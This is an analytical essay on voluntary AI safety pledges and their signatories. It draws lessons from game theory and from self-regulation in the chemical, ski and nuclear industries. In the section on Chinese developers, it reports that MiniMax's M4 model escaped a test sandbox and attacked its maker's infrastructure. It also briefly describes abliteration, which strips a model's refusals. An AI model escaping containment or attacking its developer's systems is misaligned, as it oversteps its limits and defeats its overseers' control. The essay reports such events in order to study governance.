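All five companies would be far better off if everybody took the precaution, yet only two will sign an agreement to do so. Neither of the two wants to leave, because the other would lose 1 by continuing alone and so would stop too, and both would gain nothing. A third company stays out because joining would reduce its gain from 6 to 5. An agreement among all five would fail because a company could increase its gain from 11 to 12 by leaving. The other four could punish it only by giving up their own precautions, and they won't, since they still gain 8 each by continuing.

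Now suppose that the precaution costs 13 instead of 4. If all five companies take it, each gains 2. If one leaves, the remaining four would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the company that left loses its gain of 2. Because the threat to stop is now credible, all five sign, but together they gain only 10, compared with the 55 they could have gained when the precaution cost 4. In general, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, which is two in the first case (4/3) and five in the second (13/3). Barrett concludes that wide agreements are stable only when there is little to gain from them.

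A minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once a stated number of parties have joined, may help. If the cheap precaution came with a clause requiring all five companies to sign, a company that refused would expect 0 instead of 12, so it would sign and receive 11. But the company knows that if it refused, the other four could gain 8 each by dropping the clause, so the clause deters free riding only if the group cannot easily rewrite it.

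Nearly all international environmental treaties have a minimum-participation clause, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, so Barrett suggests that the clause usually helps countries coordinate rather than stopping free riders. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) likewise describes these clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. The same uncertainty held back players in the minimum-effort game, so a clause could reassure a careful company that it will not have to bear the burden alone. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call has a minimum-participation clause.

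Economists disagree about how widely Barrett's result applies. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that it depends on particular formulas for costs and benefits, and identify conditions under which a large group can hold together even when cooperation would bring large gains. *Modesty may pay* notes that the standard model cannot explain the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which nearly every country joined. Barrett also urges caution in applying the theory to companies, because they can often cooperate through contracts that courts will enforce, though the AI companies have signed pledges instead.

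The example also treats safety as the sum of all companies' precautions, each of which adds the same amount of safety for everyone. This assumption fits loss of control but not a pure weakest-link hazard, where an outsider that takes no precautions destroys the protection it would otherwise have gained from the signatories.

### What the signatures of 2025 and 2026 show

The White House accord of September 2026 began with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before, where, according to Stan, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent around a draft, and Huang gathered support for it among the lunch guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials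 had helped shape the text.

The accord has fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Meta had refused a much more detailed European text a year earlier, so a draft from its chief executive was unlikely to ask for more than a reluctant company would accept. But Meta's reluctance cannot fully explain why the accord asks for so little. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and his officials helped word the accord. It does require an outside auditor, which the Seoul text does not.

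Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. AFP does not say why Microsoft didn't sign. Both companies had already accepted the longer European text, so they are unlikely to have found four short duties too demanding. Zuckerberg wanted an accord that the whole industry could accept, but two of the largest companies did not sign even though the group kept its demands modest.

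According to Stanciuc, Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later, but Google, Meta and the United States did not, though the US Treasury Secretary had joined the discussions.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives better evidence of who is willing, because it is more detailed and is tied to a law. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

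Meta declined the whole Code, objecting that the rules would hold back innovation and accusing Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). xAI said that it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. More than a year later, the Commission's list still showed the same position for both companies.

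| Company | White House accord | Paris Call | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | No | Signed |
| Microsoft | No | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | No | No | Signed |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | No | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | Signed | No | No |

Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not release it from the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on every provider of general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that these rules require developers of the most advanced models to address cybersecurity risks and loss of human control. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Because the Act bound Meta anyway, the Code's drafters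 did not need its consent, and Meta could not force them to weaken the text.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that even under the law, developers still partly decide what "frontier" and "safe" mean, and when they have tested enough. A reluctant company that can no longer veto the text may therefore still have some influence over the standard.

### Companies outside the Western pledges

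No Chinese developer appears among the signatories of the Code or the accord, or among the companies that signed in Paris. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but they were among the signatories that still had no safety framework at the end of 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on METR's list of Seoul signatories.

Chinese companies also publish few safety results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had a result published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

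Chinese companies have joint pledges of their own. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on AI agents and personal data, with Baidu among the companies involved, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among the 20 founders of a broader "self-discipline convention" on AI agents, led by a research institute under China's industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures, which include security defences, internal oversight and user protection. About half promote the industry itself, for example by making different companies' agents work together or speeding up their use in factories. None is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. A ministry's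 institute may be able to press companies in ways that a Western industry body cannot, even without a penalty in the text.

Some Chinese companies have become more cautious without any joint pledge requiring it. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks around the start of December 2026, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. It had never promised such a policy. MiniMax, a Seoul signatory, strengthened its defences after its new M4 model escaped from a sandbox in tests and attacked the company's own infrastructure. It also withheld some of M4's abilities from the public version. Whether a company has signed a pledge therefore does not reliably predict what it will do.

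Developers of open-weight models are harder to fit into a pledge because they publish weights that anyone can download, run and alter. One example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world in August 2026, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). Developers who signed the Paris Call must be able to shut down models within their control. An open-weight developer can keep that promise even though it cannot shut down the copies other people run.

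The Paris text is even milder on safeguards. In the version published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing that risk while preserving the benefits of open weights, but promise no particular step. The signatories include Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which release open models, and Hugging Face, which distributes them. Underdal's law would predict mild wording in a text that needed their signatures, though other signatories may have preferred mild wording too.

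### Three ways to design a pledge

In the earlier example, six companies would accept at most eight, six, six, four, two and one weeks of outside testing. Suppose that none would arrange any without a pledge, and that each does exactly what it signs.

| Design | What the companies sign | Shortest test at any company | Total testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text, low demands | All six sign for one week | 1 week | 6 weeks |
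| Small group, high demands | Four sign for four weeks | None | 16 weeks |
| Tiers | All six sign for one week, and four of them go up to four | 1 week | 18 weeks |

If every week of testing adds the same amount of safety, the small group achieves almost three times as much as the broad text, but if safety depends on the least careful company, the small group achieves nothing. The broad text may also achieve nothing, because one week may be too short to find a dangerous flaw. It may also lead the public to believe that all six companies are safe.

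A small group of signatories can only delay the misuse of AI to make a biological weapon. Its safeguards help as long as its models have dangerous capabilities that no poorly guarded outside model has. Once an outsider releases a comparable model, the benefit largely ends, and if the weights are open, nobody can recall the copies. Protection against theft has the same limit. Good security at the leading companies keeps their most capable models from thieves, but thieves have little reason to steal a model if they can download one as good.

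A small group achieves more against loss of control. If six companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26%. If three of them cut their risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 17%. Attacks on computer networks lie in between. For safety research and defensive tools, a small group of able companies may be enough.

Governments have also issued a demanding statement without the most important parties. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. AFP reports that the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign. The American and Chinese governments have the most direct authority over the leading developers, so the countries that signed could do little to apply their standard to those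 developers.

Tiered pledges do best in the table because they keep every company in while letting the willing do more. The EU Code is partly tiered, since xAI could accept one chapter without the others. The Montreal Protocol gave countries different deadlines. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries had phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the Protocol covered, by 1995, and the whole world had by 2010.

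Tiers work only if companies have a reason to move up. Signatories of the EU Code gain legal certainty. *Earth stewardship* describes a climate club, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, whose members give one another trade benefits that outsiders cannot get. Without a reward of this kind, a company could stay on the lowest tier and still benefit from the reputation of a signatory, much as weak performers did in the chemical industry. Setting a date for closing the lowest tier would make that harder.

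### Can a weak pledge grow stronger?

Supporters of broad texts reply that companies can sign something modest now and tighten it later. The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. In 1987, 24 countries agreed to reduce their production and use of CFCs. Every member of the United Nations later ratified the treaty, and the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

But Montreal had several advantages that the AI pledges lack. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available and that most countries expected to gain more than they lost. Barrett adds that industrial countries wanted to ban the chemicals even if nobody else did. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a manufacturer could not move to one of them and keep selling to members. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable deterrent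 to free riders. Montreal's parent treaty also lets members adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority if they fail to reach consensus, so one reluctant country cannot block it.

Montreal therefore supports starting with the willing and making it costly to stay out, at least as much as it supports starting with a weak text for everyone. The theoretical model in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) gives a compatible result. In it, a group that starts small can grow large over time, and its members face a trade-off between a narrow, deep and lasting agreement and a broad, shallow one.

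Some AI pledges have become stronger and others weaker. The Seoul text called for safety frameworks, which the 2023 commitments had not, and the White House accord gained deadlines nine weeks after the companies signed it. Over the same years, four leading developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous.

Hovi and Sprinz help explain why nothing stopped them. When a rule stays in force until all members agree to change it, the member that most wants the rule can block its repeal. After the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, for example, any permanent member of the Security Council could keep them in place. An AI company, by contrast, can rewrite its own safety framework without asking the other signatories. A pledge could instead let a majority of signatories strengthen the shared duties but require unanimous agreement to weaken any of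 them. A company that objected could still leave, but it would have to leave publicly.

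## What happened when other industries policed themselves without penalties?

American chemical companies made a joint safety promise in the late 1980s that, like the AI pledges, had no working penalty for breaking it. Its results are easier to judge because the federal government has collected yearly reports of toxic emissions from large factories since 1987. Researchers could compare companies that made the promise with companies that did not. The members did no better on pollution, and did worse in some studies, although one study found that they had fewer serious accidents.

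### Why chemical companies made a promise together

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A leak at the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed soon after. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, and everyone else blamed them all.

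King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this shared good name a "reputational" commons. A commons is a resource that many people use and any of them can spoil, such as a fishing ground. One careless chemical company could damage the reputation of hundreds of others, and a careful company could do little on its own to repair the damage.

One company's pollution harms the other companies in its industry mainly through public opinion, so a trade association can protect its members by improving opinion without reducing the pollution. A fishing village doesn't have that option, because overfishing depletes the fish whatever anybody thinks about it. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government regarded as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

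The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched its Responsible Care programme at the end of the decade and made participation a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. The codes described the procedures and staff a company should have, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

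Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Even so, by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the model, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries had copied it.

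### Did members clean up faster?

Supporters expected such programmes to work even without penalties because chief executives would be embarrassed to report poor progress in front of their peers, managers would absorb new values, and engineers would share methods that worked. Sceptics expected companies to exploit the programmes. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004), which draws on Lenox's earlier comparison with Nash of four trade-association programmes, lists adverse selection and moral hazard among the dangers. Adverse selection occurs when a weak pledge attracts the companies that most need a good reputation and least intend to earn it. Moral hazard occurs when a company makes less effort because membership protects it from criticism.

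King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the plants.

The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that stayed out. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

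After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

The evidence that members fell behind is not conclusive. In one statistical model, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members relative to their lines of business. In another, which controls for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But the second model relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme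 did not make members improve faster than other companies. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have cited that decline even if its programme had not caused it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised some of the data behind this result. King and Lenox had estimated changes in a plant's size partly from a production ratio that the plant itself reported. Plants reported this ratio so inconsistently that one whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

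In their own study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. Firms join Responsible Care as a whole, so conditions at one plant can affect whether another plant belongs to a member. For example, if local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs Dow less. That makes its Louisiana plant more likely to belong to a member, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. The researchers used these links between plants to estimate how membership itself affected a plant's emissions.

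Early versions of the study found no improvement, and some calculations showed a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another with the same owner. The estimate could be wrong if engineers do share what they learn, although the assumption passed statistical tests.

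### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents than for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that caused at least one death or put three people in hospital. Membership reduced these by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%.

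The economists also matched members' plants with plants that had been about equally likely to belong, and found a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that official pressure over pollution makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect its accidents. A manager under such pressure might well become more careful about everything, which would make the larger estimate too high. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year, so this is substantial evidence that a pledge without penalties can do some good.

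The results probably differ because accidents and routine emissions harm different people. An explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and stops production, so a manager who learns a better safety procedure from another member has a strong reason to use it. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. King and Lenox had argued that sharing good practice works best when the improvement also benefits the company that makes it, and the accident study fits that argument.

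### Did outside certification help?

The chemical industry eventually accepted part of the criticism. When Lenox criticised the programme again in 2002, its defenders replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since cited a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

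*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how certification became compulsory. From 1996 members could volunteer for a peer review. In 2002 the association announced compulsory certification by independent auditors, partly because government rules by then covered 75% of the programme's activities, up from 13% in 1988, and membership no longer distinguished a company much. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

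The auditors visited headquarters and plants. They checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but no rule set a limit on its emissions.

Economists then compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

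Certification may have helped despite these results. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any that cleaned up before 2005 would have made the later change look smaller. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement is hard to detect. But if self-assessment had been hiding a lot of neglect and the audits had ended it, the difference should have shown up at least in the emissions study.

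In the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), members report a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and nearly 1,200 audited facilities. Without a figure for similar plants outside Responsible Care, we can't tell how much of that reduction would have happened anyway.

### Ski resorts under threat of regulation

The National Ski Areas Association, the trade body for American ski resorts, founded a similar programme, Sustainable Slopes, in 2000. At the time the US Forest Service was revising its plans for public land, and one proposal would have stopped resorts from expanding in the Colorado forest that contains Vail and Aspen. *Is greener whiter?* (Rivera 2011) treats the programme as one way the industry resisted such limits.

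*Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) studied the first years of the ski industry's voluntary environmental programme at resorts in the western states. The programme had no outside oversight, specific standards or sanctions. Participating resorts were more likely than others to get poor marks on a scorecard compiled by conservation groups, according to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*. Rivera and De Leon concluded that resorts could expect a greener reputation without doing more than the law already required.

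This evidence is weaker than the chemical data. The Los Angeles Times' *Ski resorts not so green* noted that the marks came from a campaigning body, the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition. Campaigners may mark a resort down for plans they oppose, such as a new ski run. The scores also show how resorts were performing, not whether joining had changed their performance, so they are better evidence of what kind of resort joined than of the programme's effect.

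Ski Area Management's *Clearing the air on Sustainable Slopes* reported that some people in the industry thought it unfair to expect a trade organisation to enforce a voluntary charter, and held each resort responsible for its own conduct. Even critics accepted that the association could do little to enforce it. This is a fair defence of the association, but it leaves a careless resort answerable to nobody. Resorts kept signing despite the criticism. The programme had 177 members at the time, and NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes* now reports more than 200.

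### A standard that costs money to join

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management launched in 1996, has a better record. To be certified, a factory must review its environmental practices, write a plan, name the people responsible for it and have a way to correct problems. The factory may declare its own compliance, but the International Organization for Standardization strongly encourages it to hire an outside auditor. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and the audits recur every year.

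*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) compared 3,709 American factories, of which 151 had the certificate by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each factory spent in breach of air pollution rules. The average was 11.4%, and certification reduced the share by about 7.7 percentage points. The estimate is rough because so few factories were certified, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of over 3,000 factories, found that certified factories also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

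The standard has no clear penalty for members that break its rules, which is why they call its sword weak. They suggest that the audits deter deliberate neglect and that the management system catches breaches caused by ignorance of the rules. The price of entry may also help. Paying for an annual audit is a better sign of a company's intentions than signing a free pledge, because an audit is more trouble for a company with something to hide.

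Later research is less favourable. Nemati (2019) cites several studies that found no effect on pollution, and suggests that some heavy polluters may seek the certificate to reduce public pressure and government inspections.

Two differences may explain why the certification that the chemical industry modelled on ISO 14001 had a different result. First, factories choose whether to seek the ISO certificate, and those that do may already intend to improve. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully remove a difference in intentions. Responsible Care made certification compulsory for every member, so it is a better test of how an audit affects a company that doesn't want one. Second, the results concern different outcomes. An auditor who finds that a factory is breaking a specific legal rule can tell the manager what to fix, whereas the chemical auditors had no emissions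 limit to apply.

| Programme | Required outside check | What researchers measured | How members compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | None | Toxic emissions | No better, or worse |
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | None | Serious accidents | Better |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Certification of management systems | Emissions and accidents | No detectable change from certification |
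| Sustainable Slopes | None | Conservation groups' marks | Worse |
| ISO 14001 | Not required, but strongly encouraged | Breaches of air rules; emissions | Better in early studies, mixed in later ones |

### Why were the results so weak?

A programme can disappoint because poor performers join it, which an entry test would prevent; because members reduce their efforts after joining, which inspections would catch; or because it requires too little, which only stricter terms would fix.

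Adverse selection clearly happened in the chemical industry, where both the founding members and the firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than comparable firms. The ski resorts' marks suggest it happened there too. But adverse selection cannot explain why members failed to catch up. If anything, a group of dirty members should have improved faster than everyone else, because dirty firms usually have the cheapest improvements still to make. King and Lenox found that firms with high emissions tended to improve faster the following year, though some of that was probably an ordinary year following a bad one.

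It is not always bad for a pledge to attract poor performers. If one careless company can cause the harm, the pledge needs to include that company. The pledge does damage when such a company improves its reputation by joining but doesn't change its practices.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger provide the best evidence that members relaxed, because they tried to remove the effect of which companies chose to join and still found that membership increased pollution. King and Lenox describe how this could happen. When every company displays the same logo, outsiders find it harder to tell a clean one from a dirty one, and after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. The accident study counts against a general decline in care, though, because members seem to have become more careful about explosions even as they relaxed about pollution.

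The wording of the codes and the results of certification both suggest that the programme required too little. A company with high emissions could pass every audit if it had a system for managing them. This explanation fits the period after 2005 best, because auditors were by then checking whether companies kept their promises. No study has tested it directly by giving some members a strict numerical target and others a loose one. The early ISO 14001 results are a reason for caution, because that standard also requires a management system rather than a particular level of pollution.

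### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

The AI pledges resemble Responsible Care most in what companies agree to do. Under the White House accord, each company sets its own standards for the controls that its outside auditor assesses, much as chemical companies set their own targets. The chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that such an audit may change little unless somebody also sets a safety level for the auditor to check.

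Adverse selection is harder to find among AI companies. The founding signatories of 2023 were mostly leading developers, and they scored better than the companies that joined later. Meta signed the short accord but refused the EU's longer Code, which is the pattern the theory predicts. But Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so the accord did not attract only companies looking for an easy promise.

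The largest difference between the chemical and AI industries is in measurement. Researchers could study chemical companies because factories had to report their releases of hundreds of named substances to the government, whether or not they had joined an industry program. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No AI company files a comparable yearly report on how well it guards its model weights or how often its staff override a safety test. A frontier AI company that relaxed after signing a pledge could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a chemical company, and researchers took about ten years to establish even the chemical companies' record.

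Researchers studying the chemical industry also had many similar companies to compare, since fewer than 200 of some 1,500 firms were members. There are only a few frontier developers, and most of them sign at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm typically adopts a self-regulatory programme at once, which makes its effect hard to identify. If AI accidents fell after the accord, researchers would struggle to separate its effect from those of new laws, better techniques and more capable models.

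A small group has some advantages. Six chief executives can notice which of them is lagging much more easily than 160 can, and embarrassment may work better among people who meet often. King and Lenox mention the small number of companies as one reason the nuclear industry's institute did better than Responsible Care, along with weaker competition and a government regulator that could punish offenders. AI companies are also few in number, but they don't share the other two advantages to any great extent.

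The chemical studies also measure averages, which suit a harm that adds up across factories but not a weakest-link hazard such as the theft of model weights. In their early analysis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a few members' plants reduced pollution because of the programme while a much larger group increased it. Such a mixed result would do more damage with a weakest-link hazard than it did with pollution.

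The fall in chemical accidents is the most hopeful precedent, but it applies to some AI hazards better than others. A pledge without penalties is more likely to improve a company's control of its own models than its protection against misuse that harms other people, because a model that escapes can damage the company's own systems.

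## Can peer review pull up the worst performer?

The chemical industry relied first on members' self-reports and later on hired auditors. American nuclear power companies instead chose peer review, in which experts from other members inspect a company's practices under agreed rules. Their record is directly relevant to the White House accord because Trump expected its signatories to police one another.

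### How nuclear companies inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Thirty years later another commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, described how the system worked at the time:

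1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are power company employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and a third are peers who join for that one inspection. The peers cannot come from the company under inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant, where it observes operations, maintenance and training, including how operators handle emergencies on a simulator.
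3. The team writes a report, and the plant receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The plant replies with a plan for each problem, and INPO follows up most closely at the weakest plants.
4. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every site. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot.
5. The industry's mutual insurer looks at the grades and charges the best plants lower premiums.

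About 40% of sites had a grade of 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. That made roughly seven to ten of the 66 sites weak, and every chief executive knew which ones. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, so low grades stayed private.

Besides embarrassing people, the private meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer", according to one chief executive quoted by the oil spill commission. Other companies may then lend staff to the weak plant.

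Nuclear companies help the worst performer among them because they expect to suffer from its mistakes. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes how companies that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" united against the threat from unsafe members. Some of the harm they share is financial. Under a US federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator must pay an extra premium after a major accident at anyone's plant, as Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance and liability for AI.

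The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes INPO's own account of its work. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members. Its review process has changed since 2010. INPO follows each plant's data continuously and sends a team about every two years, or a larger team if the plant is doing badly.

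If a member does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive approaches the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend its membership. Suspension would be expensive. The mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires a company that leaves INPO to show that it has equivalent oversight. No company had ever left, but the oil spill commission thought the insurer would quickly consider cancelling the cover of one that did.

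The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator, inspects the same plants and can shut them down. When INPO finds something a company is legally required to report, it tells the company, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't report it. Confidentiality therefore protects frank conversation without hiding breaches of the law.

### The Peach Bottom case

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. A senior company executive forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

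Inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". He then sent a letter about management's defensive attitude, had a small team check progress and met privately with the company's two top executives. In the autumn of 1986 the grade improved to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had assigned to the control room to make its operators more professional. They had told management first, without success. In later interviews, people who had worked there described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

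INPO had more influence once the plant closed. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach had not changed, and in the autumn inspectors gave the plant another rating of 5. The company at first refused to let INPO see its interview records, but gave way when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

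Pate pointed out in his letter that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He called for outsiders in senior posts and asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and the rest of the industry learned that INPO had real power.

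Peer review identified the laggard early and helped to change its leadership, but it took a government order to stop the reactors. According to Pate's chronology, INPO noticed the decline 27 months before the shutdown and gave its lowest grade almost 15 months before it, but the reactors were still running when the engineers went to the NRC. That is a long delay if one failure is enough to cause a disaster. The NRC had also been criticising the company's management since 1986. The chronology therefore supports a more modest claim than that of the oil spill commission, which credited INPO's warnings with prompting the shutdown.

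In the letter, Pate also wrote that Philadelphia Electric's response to criticism included so many monitors, advisers and committees that he thought its managers would feel less responsible. The four layers of oversight in the White House accord could have the same effect if an AI company's staff came to treat safety as the auditors' job.

### Did the inspections make plants safer?

American plants have improved greatly since INPO's founding. The oil spill commission reported that they had far fewer emergency shutdowns and that what it called "collective radiation accident rates" were a sixth of their 1980s level. At the end of 2024, the median plant was able to produce more than 93% of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year. But INPO also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and that members are struggling to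 reach their target of halving serious equipment and staff failures from the 2021 level.

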